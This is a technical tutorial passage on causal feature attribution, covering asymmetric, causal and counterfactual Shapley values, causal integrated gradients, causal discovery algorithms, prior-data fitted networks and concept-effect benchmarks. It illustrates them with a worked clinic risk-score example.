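Ordinary Shapley values give equal scores to features that carry the same information, a property called symmetry. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop this property. Their method still adds features one at a time, but each order π has its own weight w(π):

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\pi_{<i}\cup\{i\})-v(\pi_{<i})\bigr]$$

Here π_{<i} is the group of features that come before i, and v is the conditional version, which uses observed values. Equal weights on all orders give ordinary Shapley values. To favour root causes, the user gives zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before one of its known causes, and equal weights to the rest.

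The clinic's graph allows only one order: exercise, weight, glucose. The expected risk score rises from 0 to 0.56, then to 0.70, then to 1, so the attribution scores are 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30. Weight gets only 0.14 because the patient's lack of exercise already accounts for most of their high weight. The method also works with part of a graph. If the clinic knew only that exercise comes before the other two features, two orders would remain, and the attribution scores would be 0.56, 0.08 and 0.36.

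Frye and colleagues tried this on census data, with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The only ordering they required was that age, sex, native country and race come before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They attributed about 3% of the network's accuracy to sex, which is notable because always predicting the more common outcome would already be right for 76% of people.

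Putting effects before their causes can help detect discrimination. In university admissions, an auditor may accept that men and women apply to different departments and that some departments admit fewer applicants. If department joins before gender, gender's score includes only the influence that department doesn't account for. A nonzero score suggests that gender affects admission in some other way.

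### Setting features in the body

Asymmetric Shapley values still condition on observed values, which is a problem when two features have a hidden common cause, such as the steroid in the earlier example. *Causal Shapley Values* therefore uses v(S) = E[f | do(X_S = x_S)], where the intervention changes the patient's body and its effects follow the arrows of the causal graph. It then averages over all feature orders, as ordinary Shapley values do.

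For the flagged patient, exercise adds 0.56 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.32 in the order where only glucose comes before it, and nothing once weight is set. Its average over the six orders is (2 × 0.56 + 0.32) / 6 = 0.24. The conditional score was slightly lower, at 0.22, because observing high glucose already suggests high weight and leaves exercise less to add, whereas setting glucose has no effect on weight.

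The method can also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the effect of a feature's new value when the features not yet set keep their current distribution. The indirect part comes from the change that the new value causes in those other features.

| Scores for the flagged patient | Exercise | Weight | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
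| Conditional | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Causal | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Direct part of the causal score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Indirect part of the causal score | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |

Exercise's score is entirely indirect because the model doesn't use exercise as an input. Weight's score has a direct part, because weight is an input, and an indirect part, because weight also raises glucose.

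*Causal Shapley Values* shows why the graph matters by comparing four graphs that fit the same data equally well. The model uses only one of two correlated features. The unused feature may cause the used one, result from it, or share a hidden cause with it, or the two may influence each other. Marginal scores never credit the unused feature, while conditional scores always do. Causal scores credit it only when changing it would change the used feature. Asymmetric scores can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence.

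A model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. gives a more realistic example. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,200 for a day in December 2012, both with temperatures of about 13°C. Marginal scores attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal scores reflected this by crediting both season and temperature. Asymmetric scores gave season most of the credit. The paper presents the causal scores as the most natural of the three, but leaves user studies to later work.

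### Choosing between the two

Asymmetric scores can change abruptly when a user adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a score of 1/4. If the user adds a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model have not changed. The causal scores stay at 1/4 each.

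In other cases, putting causes first gives the more sensible answer. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that even with two features, one can seem relevant only because the method considers it together with the other. For example, a recent meal raises a glucose reading but doesn't cause diabetes, so a good model would subtract the meal's effect. If the reading is 2 and one unit comes from a meal, the model outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The marginal scores are 2 for the reading and −1 for the meal, and the causal scores are 1.5 and −0.5. With causes first, the reading gets 1 and the meal gets 0, which makes sense because knowing only about the meal doesn't help predict diabetes.

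*Causal Shapley Values* suggests putting causes first when the order in time is clear. Otherwise it tends to favor the symmetric version, which is less sensitive to mistakes in the graph. Users don't need a complete graph for either version. They can sort features into ordered groups and state whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.

### Following the graph with gradients

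Shapley methods need many model runs, which is a problem for data with thousands of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) speeds up the calculation of causal Shapley values and applies it to two real datasets. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid Shapley values altogether. Their method works in three steps:

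1. For each feature with causes in the graph, fit a surrogate that predicts the feature from those causes.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, as in ordinary integrated gradients. At each step, divide every feature's movement into a part that its causes predict and a remainder.
3. Give the feature credit for the remainder, and give its causes credit for the predicted part.

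The score of feature i is then

$$R_i=\int_0^1 g_i\,r_i'\,d\alpha+\sum_{j}\int_0^1 g_j\,s_{ij}\,z_i'\,d\alpha$$

where α is the position on the path, g_i is the model's derivative with respect to feature i, and z_i′ is how fast the feature moves. The part of that movement that the feature's causes don't predict is r_i′. The slope s_ij is the change in feature j that the surrogate predicts for each unit of feature i, and the sum covers the features that i directly affects. The first integral is the direct effect, and the sum is the indirect effect through one arrow.

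The flagged patient's weight is higher than the average patient's by 1. Lack of exercise predicts 0.8 of this difference, so exercise gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and weight gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Glucose is also higher by 1, and weight predicts half of that difference, so the 0.6 from glucose splits into 0.30 for glucose and 0.30 for weight. The totals are 0.32 for exercise, 0.38 for weight and 0.30 for glucose.

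These totals include effects only one arrow back in the graph, so they miss exercise's effect on glucose through weight. Michiels and colleagues also offer a two-arrow version, which moves 0.24 from weight to exercise. The scores become 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30, the same as the asymmetric Shapley values with causes first. In both versions, the scores add up to the full change in output.

### How well it finds causes

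Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and known equations. They compared each method's ranking of features with the ranking by true causal effect, which they defined as the change in output when one feature moves from its baseline to its actual value and the features it affects change accordingly. For root features, which have no causes in the graph, their method's ranking matched the true one nearly perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional SHAP did much worse. The comparison with causal Shapley values is not quite even, because the researchers had to estimate those values from a few random feature orders, only four in the largest tests.

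Root features are also the easiest case for this method. For the clinic's patient, the true effects by this definition are 0.56 for exercise, 0.70 for weight and 0.60 for glucose. The two-arrow scores rank the three features in the opposite order. The effects overlap and add up to 1.86, but the scores must divide 1.0 without counting anything twice, and the method gives the overlap to the root. A person deciding what to change therefore needs the effects rather than the scores. Michiels and colleagues found that their method also did best across all features in the artificial data, but they warn that it may underrate features in the middle of a graph.

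The second test used simulated cells with about 2,400 genes. A network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the attribution methods had to find the transcription factors (genes that control other genes) driving the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the best version of causal integrated gradients scored about 98, higher than every method that didn't use the graph. The graph itself may explain this result, since it already shows which genes control others. However, the rankings also changed correctly between cells at different stages, even though the graph was the same for all of them. Causal integrated gradients identified the relevant transcription factors in all six transitions between stages, compared with two for DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and none for ordinary integrated gradients.

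The third test used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an antiviral response. A network with 6,941 input genes predicted which cells had received the treatment. Nobody knows the true graph here, so the researchers built one from a database of published findings. They judged the results against transcription factors that a separate program had identified as responding to the treatment. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors above other genes more strongly than the two comparison methods did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large.

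The method did worse at finding differentially expressed genes, whose activity differs between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, 34–52% of its ten top-ranked genes were differentially expressed, against 94–100% for DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that genes that control the response often change little themselves, which is plausible, but the test can't fully establish it. The comparison was with all other genes, so a method that ranked transcription factors higher in general, whether or not they responded to interferon, could also do well. The ordinary scores would be more useful to a biologist who wants a marker of treatment, while the causal ranking offers candidates to test for someone choosing which genes to switch off in an experiment.

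### When the supplied graph is wrong

Michiels and colleagues also introduced errors into the graph of the simulated cells by removing, reversing or adding arrows among the genes that drive development. They then measured how well the method still found the transcription factors. With the correct graph, the score was 97.8.

| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
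| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows distort the scores most, as the clinic example shows. Removing the arrow from exercise to weight shifts exercise's credit to weight, giving scores of 0 for exercise, 0.70 for weight and 0.30 for glucose. Reversing both arrows, so that glucose affects weight and weight affects exercise, gives 0, 0.20 and 0.80. The surrogates do not reveal the reversal, because exercise and weight predict each other equally well.

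Added arrows did little harm, probably because the surrogate learned to ignore them. An extra arrow from exercise to glucose would leave the clinic's scores unchanged, since exercise doesn't help predict glucose once weight is known. But false arrows may do more harm in practice, because experts are most likely to draw them between features that correlate. If a steroid explained the whole link between weight and glucose, a surrogate for a false arrow from weight to glucose would learn a coefficient of 0.5, and weight would get undeserved credit.

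An imperfect graph can still be better than none. In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, Roos and colleagues (2026) found that even when they had learned the wrong set of possible graphs, their scores were closer to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional scores in most settings. Users can also compute the scores for several graphs. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur describes a study of social inequality and the spread of COVID-19 that considered three plausible partial graphs. A feature's high score is more trustworthy if it holds under all of them than if it depends on a disputed arrow.

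### Explaining one event

Causal Shapley values average over everyone who might share some of the patient's values. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, instead ask how this particular case would have turned out if some of its features had been different. For a group of features Z, they calculate

$$\mathrm{NTE}(Z)=\mathbb{E}_{u'}\bigl[Y(u)-Y_{Z(u')}(u)\bigr]$$

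Here u stands for everything unobserved about this case, such as the patient's noise terms, and u′ for the same things in a randomly chosen case. The formula gives the features in Z the values they have in the random case, keeps everything else about the actual case, and measures how much the outcome Y changes. If the data don't determine u, the calculation averages over the values of u that fit the observations. Counterfactual Shapley values use NTE(Z) in place of v in the Shapley formula.

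Attribution methods need to change several features together. If it rains while a sprinkler is running, removing only the rain or only the sprinkler leaves the grass wet, so neither change reveals an effect. Removing both leaves the grass dry, and the Shapley formula divides the credit for that effect between them.

For the clinic's patient, the counterfactual scores are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, the same as the causal ones, because all the equations are linear. The two kinds of score can differ when an effect varies between people. Suppose a drug cures people who carry a certain gene but prevents everyone else from recovering on their own. If half the population carries the gene, the recovery rate is 50% with or without the drug, so the drug's average effect, and therefore its causal score, is zero. But a patient who took the drug and recovered must be a carrier and would have stayed ill without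 it, so the drug's counterfactual score for that patient is positive.

Lee and colleagues set three requirements for an attribution:

- **Causal admissibility.** A feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations.
- **Explanatory power.** A feature gets a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. Without this requirement, a method could pass by giving every feature zero.
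- **Normality.** If a feature has the same effect in two settings but its value is more unusual in one of them, it gets more credit there. A forest fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people name the lightning because oxygen is always present.

The paper proves that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three criteria, although they meet explanatory power only in a weaker form that allows rare exceptions. It reports finding no earlier method that did. Normality describes how people usually explain events, which may not suit someone who wants to prevent them, because an ordinary cause can be the easiest one to remove.

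These scores require more than a causal graph. In a trial of the drug, half of the patients in each group would recover, as if the drug did nothing. Even with a perfect experiment and a correct graph, we could not tell whether the drug had cured this patient. In a test on images of coloured digits, Lee and colleagues report a range for each score instead of a single value. Gao and Zhao's measure has the same problem, but they obtain a single value by assuming how the hidden factors in different hypothetical situations are related.

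Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use these values to work out which actions earned a reward in programs that learn by trial and error. They add a fourth requirement, that actions with larger effects get more credit. They test this in a small game where the first action leads either to a skill branch, where the last action decides the reward, or to a luck branch, where a coin toss does. Of the methods tested, only theirs gave the first action more credit on the skill branch and also gave the last action none on the luck branch. They also have to assume how chance would have played out after a different action, but a program can at least replay a game, whereas a clinic can't replay a patient's treatment.

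### From scores to actions

Recourse means something a person can do to get a different decision. For the clinic's patient, raising exercise by 1 is enough, since it lowers the risk score to 0.44. A counterfactual explanation that changes only the model's inputs misses this option and can also misjudge how much a person has to change. These are the smallest single changes that bring the score down to 0.5:

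| Feature to change | Other inputs stay fixed | Effects follow the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Impossible | +0.89 |
| Weight | −1.25 | −0.71 |
| Glucose | −0.83 | −0.83 |

The patient has to lose much less weight than the earlier counterfactual suggested, since losing weight also lowers glucose.

None of the scores directly shows what a person should change. Exercise has the lowest causal Shapley value of the three features, yet it may be the most practical thing to change. A developer who wants to give advice should therefore calculate the effect of each action a person can take, which excludes setting their own glucose to a chosen value.

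Recourse also depends on the strength of each arrow. If one unit of exercise lowered weight by 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same increase in exercise would lower the patient's score only to 0.72. The patient could follow the advice exactly and still be flagged, even though every arrow in the graph was correct.

### Describing the model or the world

The main objection to all these methods is that they credit features the model never uses. A patient who reads that exercise contributed 0.24 may reasonably assume that the clinic entered their exercise into the program. For someone checking the formula, that score is wrong. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguished the numbers entered into a model from the real features behind them, and recommended marginal scores.

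*Causal Shapley Values* rejects this separation because marginal scores ignore root causes that act through other features. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant for debugging models. In a position paper, Karimi (2026) goes further and argues that for explainable AI in general "the target is reality itself", and that explanations without causal assumptions lack rigour.

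Karimi's argument is strongest for people who want to act on an explanation, but it doesn't show that these scores identify causes of the real outcome. The scores account for real causal effects only up to the model's inputs. Beyond that, they explain the model's output, which may depend on something that doesn't cause the real outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example with the graph X → M → Y, where the task is to explain X using M and Y. Ordinary SHAP gives M a score of 0.219. A causal version correctly reduces Y's score to zero but raises M's to 0.357, although M is an effect of X. Similarly, a diabetes model that relied on thirst could give thirst a high causal score, even though treating thirst wouldn't cure diabetes.

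The objection is also weaker when an explanation reports direct and indirect parts separately, because exercise's direct part is then zero. But the direct parts still don't describe the formula the way marginal scores do. Weight's direct part is 0.24, while its marginal score is 0.40, because the direct part leaves out some of the weight that the patient's lack of exercise accounts for.

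## Attribution when the causal graph is unknown

All the causal scores so far rely on a graph that someone supplied. Many users have only a table of past cases and would like an algorithm to infer the graph from it, but the table alone usually isn't enough.

### Three graphs for one table

In the clinic's data, the correlation is −0.8 between exercise and weight, 0.5 between weight and glucose, and −0.4 between exercise and glucose. The chain exercise → weight → glucose produces these numbers. So does a graph in which weight affects both of the others, perhaps because heavier people find exercise harder, and so does the chain running backwards from glucose. If all the noise is normally distributed, the three graphs produce exactly the same distribution of patients, and a million more rows would not help anyone choose between them. But they disagree about what happens to the risk score when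 one feature rises by one unit in a patient's body:

| Graph | Exercise | Weight | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| exercise → weight → glucose | −0.56 | +0.70 | +0.60 |
| exercise ← weight → glucose | 0 | +0.70 | +0.60 |
| exercise ← weight ← glucose | 0 | +0.40 | +0.80 |

The earlier conclusion that more exercise would remove the patient's flag holds only under the first graph.

A causal quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions determine it uniquely, so the effect of exercise isn't identifiable here. This is normal, and Lee and colleagues cite the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions.

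The table rules out some graphs. If exercise and glucose both affected weight but not each other, they would be uncorrelated, but their correlation is −0.4. The same correlation rules out the graph in which exercise affects weight and a steroid explains the whole link between weight and glucose.

### What can settle the direction

Time order is the simplest evidence. If the clinic recorded exercise a year before weight, that later weight can't have caused the exercise.

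The shape of the noise can also help determine which way an arrow points. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is also −1 or 1. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which is −1 or 1 whatever X is. Suppose we wrongly assume that Y causes X. The best linear prediction of X is then 0.5·Y, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 and wrong by 1 when Y is 0. The error is therefore not independent of Y, so the reversed arrow must be wrong. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the errors would look like independent noise in either direction.

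LiNGAM, a method that uses this clue, requires linear effects, non-Gaussian (not normally distributed) noise and no hidden common causes.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses only patterns of independence:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, or that become independent once some of the others are known.
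3. Look for colliders, which are common effects of two unlinked variables. Two causes can be independent in general but correlated among cases with the same value of their common effect. Where the data have this pattern, point both arrows at the common effect.
4. Direct any other links whose direction follows, because the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

On the clinic's data, PC removes the link between exercise and glucose because their correlation disappears once weight is known. It leaves two links without arrows, one between exercise and weight and one between weight and glucose. A single outside fact can determine the direction of both. If doctors know that weight doesn't affect exercise, the first arrow must run from exercise to weight. The second must then run from weight to glucose, since weight would otherwise be a collider.

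PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes that effects don't cancel exactly, as they would if exercise lowered glucose through weight and raised it equally through appetite. Statisticians call this second assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations. A related algorithm, FCI, allows hidden common causes, so it usually returns fewer definite arrows.

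### A graph that includes the prediction

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applies FCI to the outputs of an image classifier. The method is for auditors who have a record of the classifier's predictions but no access to the classifier. The auditor lists properties that people can name, such as a bird's wing pattern, records them for each image, and adds the prediction as another variable. The only background knowledge the method requires is that a prediction can't cause the contents of an image.

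FCI can then link a property to the prediction in three ways:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| property → prediction | The property causes the prediction |
| property ↔ prediction | The two share a hidden cause, and the property doesn't cause the prediction |
| property ∘→ prediction | The property may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link |

Although the pixels fully determine the classifier's output, a list of named properties may omit something the classifier uses, so hidden causes still matter. Sani and colleagues show that when the list is incomplete, a property that affects the output can have a Shapley value of zero, even if that value adjusts for the other listed properties.

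They tested the method on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles. The classifier used only vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles appeared more often in images with horizontal bars, so they correlated with the prediction without affecting it. They then left horizontal bars off the list. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and linked triangles to the prediction by a hidden common cause. An auditor could also infer from that link that the list was missing something.

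Nobody knows the true causal graph for real images. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups, the attributes most consistently identified as possible causes of its output across 50 resampled datasets included wing shape and wing pattern, but not wing colour. A heatmap could not separate these three attributes.

For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, the stable possible causes were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant. But their choice of images weakens the result. Radiologists had reported no findings in the 120 comparison images, so any image with one of the seven listed findings had to come from the pneumonia group. Common findings would then be the easiest to link to the prediction, whether or not the network used them.

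Agreement with other explanation methods is even weaker evidence. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) learned a graph of survival on the Titanic and checked it against SHAP and a decision tree. Sex, ticket class and age were prominent in all three. But the paper itself objects that SHAP captures associations, so a graph that showed only associations could have passed the same check.

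### Weighting SHAP by learned effects

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use a learned graph to change the attribution scores. Their method runs PC on the features and the outcome, then uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. Where several graphs fit, it averages the possible strengths. The total effect W_i of feature i on the outcome is the sum over all paths between them, with the strengths along each path multiplied together. Each feature then gets a weight:

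$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

The method computes causal Shapley values on the learned graph, multiplies each one by γ_i, and rescales the results so that they sum to the model's output minus its average output.

In one test, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and increased coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered this graph. A version of SHAP that treats features as independent gave coffee a score of 1.82, and Causal SHAP gave it zero.

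Zero correctly describes the feature's effect on lung cancer, but it can misrepresent the feature's effect on the model's output. Suppose a diabetes model relies on thirst, a symptom of diabetes. Causal SHAP would give thirst a score of zero because no causal path leads from it to diabetes, and the rescaling would redistribute its share of the output to other features. Someone checking the model would miss the fault and see inflated scores for features that contributed less.

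On real data, where the true effects are unknown, Ng and colleagues used an insertion test. It adds features one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and measures at each step how well a random forest separates patients with a disease from those without it. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and on-manifold SHAP, a conditional version that uses no graph, scored 0.8589. The scores varied by more than 0.02 between runs, so a difference of 0.0005 is too small to show that either method is better.

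Even a large difference would not have shown that the ranking was causal. Rankings score well on the test when they put the best predictors first, and a symptom can be an excellent predictor. On a diabetes dataset, a ranking that correctly put thirst last would probably do worse than one that put it first. The test also can't show that two other graph-based methods use causal information less effectively, though Ng and colleagues take those methods' lower scores as a sign that they do.

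### Learning from simulated tables

*FADO* does not choose a graph at all. Its prior knowledge is a probability distribution over structural causal models, and the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random structural causal model from the distribution. There are 11 families, including linear equations, polynomials, small neural networks and models with hidden common causes.
2. Simulate a table of 512 cases from it.
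3. Work out the true effect of each feature on the outcome, which is possible because the equations are known.
4. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those effects from the table alone.
5. After about 1.2 million simulated tables, give the network a real one.

The effect of feature i is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

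where Y is the outcome, σ_Y is its standard deviation, and the features are standardised. The formula contains no risk model, so FADO can't explain why the clinic's program flagged anyone.

The researchers tested it on new simulated models with five features. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects:

| Method | Linear, Gaussian | Linear, non-Gaussian | Polynomial | Hidden common cause |
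|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Plain correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

FADO has the best result in every column except the one where LiNGAM's assumptions hold. SHAP does worse than plain correlation, but it wasn't designed to estimate these effects. The comparison also favours FADO because the test models came from the same families as its training models, and a real hospital's data may not resemble any of them. Size is another limit, since even a version trained on 64-feature tables reached a correlation of only 0.36 when there were many arrows between the features.

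### An average weighted by the prior

The result of 0.79 on Gaussian data may look surprising, since the direction of an arrow is often impossible to determine there. Independence patterns still exclude some graphs, and for the rest FADO makes a good guess. Training with squared error pushes its output towards

$$\hat\tau_i(D)\approx\mathbb{E}[\tau_i(M)\mid D]$$

which is the average effect over all the models M in the prior, weighted by how probable each one is given the table D. As the table grows, models that don't fit it lose their weight. Models that fit equally well keep the relative weights they had in the prior, however many rows arrive.

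The simplest case has two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, τ is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is 0. With equal prior weights the output is the average, 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. A prior that favoured X → Y by nine to one would give 1.08 from the same table. The equal-weight average is still reasonable over many such tables, because its squared error is always 0.36, while always answering 1.2 or always answering 0 risks a squared error of 1.44. But a doctor with one table and one patient needs to know which case applies. For the clinic, equal weights on the three graphs would put the effect of one unit of exercise on the risk score at about −0.19, a value none of the graphs implies.

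FADO's error bars don't reveal this problem. They come from resampling the rows of the table, which measures how much the output depends on the particular cases in it. On linear Gaussian data, the intervals that should have contained 95% of the true effects contained 39%, and only 25% for features that were true causes. Interval width was still a useful warning, since the least certain estimates tended to have the largest errors.

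### Tests on real experiments

The researchers also ran FADO on 124 randomised trials and compared its estimate for the treatment with the difference in average outcome between the treated and untreated groups. The correlation was 0.85. CausalPFN, a similar network built to estimate the effect of one named treatment, reached 0.96.

These trials are an easy case for causal inference. Because the treatment is randomised, nothing in the table affects who receives it, so subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the right answer and would, by definition, have scored 1.00 here. The result shows that FADO usually comes close to this simple calculation when the calculation is valid. It doesn't test FADO in the harder situation it is meant for, where nobody has run an experiment.

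A harder test used data from an e-mail marketing experiment, in which a retailer randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. The researchers added some misleading columns, including a leak (a copy of the outcome with noise added), and did not tell FADO which column was the treatment. FADO should have estimated an effect near the trial's value of 0.22 for the e-mail and near zero for the leak. It estimated −0.01 for the e-mail and 1.03 for the leak.

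SHAP also ranked the leak first, as it should, because the leak predicts visits almost perfectly. The same ranking is a failure for FADO, since changing a copy of the visit record can't make anyone visit. FADO also credited leaks when the researchers combined real features with simulated outcomes, giving them an average effect of 0.35 to 1.12, depending on the setting. In a physical apparatus with lamps and light sensors, it gave 0.92 to a passive sensor, more than to any of the lamps. But in small simulated graphs, it correctly gave zero to features that the outcome caused. Near-copies of the outcome may be harder because they leave so little noise to reveal the direction of causation.

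### Stating what is known

Networks like FADO make different assumptions, so choosing a network partly means choosing prior knowledge. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), existing networks differ mainly in the causal structures that their priors allow. CausalPFN assumes that the table includes every confounder, and if that is true, the effect is identifiable. Do-PFN allows any graph and has to average over the possibilities that the data leave open.

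The prior can cause errors even when the effect is identifiable. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, found that prior-data fitted networks can favour models with almost no confounding, and that the resulting bias can persist as the data grow. They propose a correction that doesn't need full retraining. They did not study FADO, but FADO's proof that its estimates converge to the true effects assumes that enough data will overrule the prior, and this assumption can fail in the networks they examined.

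A network can at least show when the causal direction is ambiguous. In *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection*, Melikechi (2026) trained one that gives, for each feature, the probability that it directly causes the outcome and the probability that the outcome directly causes it. If both are near one half, the direction is open, which FADO's single number would not show.

Better still, the user can supply the missing fact. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that accepts partial causal knowledge along with the table. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first is known to cause the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it is known not to, and 0 if this is unknown. In a two-variable example where nothing else indicated the causal direction, a network without this knowledge gave an even mixture of the predictions for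 the two directions. When the new network was given the right direction, its prediction matched the true effect. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it can't represent the steroid. But anyone who knows how a table was made can often fill in a few entries. In the e-mail experiment, a user could have entered a single −1 to record that the leaked column doesn't cause visits, but FADO has no input for such a fact.

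## Testing concepts and internal components by intervention

Changing one input and rerunning the model is easy when the input is a single number, such as a glucose level. It is harder to change a concept such as "striped" or "rude waiter", because the change may involve thousands of pixels or several words.

### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

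$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

where I is an image. The first term is the average output when every image contains the concept, and the second is the average when none does. Everything else about the images stays the same.

In an example from Goyal and colleagues, each image contains one coloured bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Of the horizontal bars, 90% are red and 10% are green, and the proportions are reversed for vertical bars. Goyal and colleagues recoloured every bar and ran the classifier on both versions. It made the same predictions, so the causal concept effect of colour was 0. But the TCAV score for colour, which measures whether moving the activations towards a concept raises the class score, was 1.0.

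A simple comparison of red and green images would also have been misleading. If the two orientations are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes, it labels 90% of the green bars vertical but only 10% of the red ones. This difference of 0.8 comes entirely from orientation. Goyal and colleagues think the same correlation between colour and orientation distorted TCAV's results. The earlier TCAV test with red triangles raised the same doubt, and recolouring the triangles would have shown whether the network used red.

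Real photographs are harder to redraw, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input. But a generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. When it adds a bicycle to a street, for example, it may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues expect their generator to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

Newer image generators allow more precise edits. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) changes one named concept, such as a smile, while keeping the image close to the original. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also changes what the edited concept would affect, using a causal graph proposed by a vision-language model. For example, changing the weather to sunny can also dry a person's hair. The demonstration used only a few generated images, and the proposed graph may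 be wrong.

The two kinds of edit measure different effects, just as typing a new weight into the clinic's program differs from changing the patient's weight. If a classifier responds to dry hair but not to the sky, sunny weather has no effect under the first kind of edit but some effect under the second, because the hair can change too. A concept effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which other things could change.

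### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

People can edit text much more easily than photographs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, an edit might keep a review's praise for the lobster but replace its complaint about a rude waiter with a description of a friendly one. Five workers then labelled each aspect of every text, and five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, and 99% of the edits achieved their goal according to most of the labellers.

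The effect of an edit on a model is its output for the edited review minus its output for the original. Abraham and colleagues compared these effects with the changes in people's ratings. For edits that turned an aspect from negative to positive, the average changes in stars were:

| Aspect | People's ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
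| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model, a BERT language model trained to predict stars, ranks the aspects in the same order as people do. Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but the model overstates the effect of service by about 45%. An explanation of this model should report 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 is closer to what readers think.

The benchmark tests whether an explanation method can estimate the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. Abraham and colleagues compared several established methods, including TCAV and a concept version of SHAP, with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the aspects the edited review would have, and uses the model's output for that review. For example, to estimate the effect of changing a rude waiter to a friendly one in a review that praises the food, it might pick any other review with good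 food and friendly service. The baseline was the best method overall, though two others matched it on at least one measure of error.

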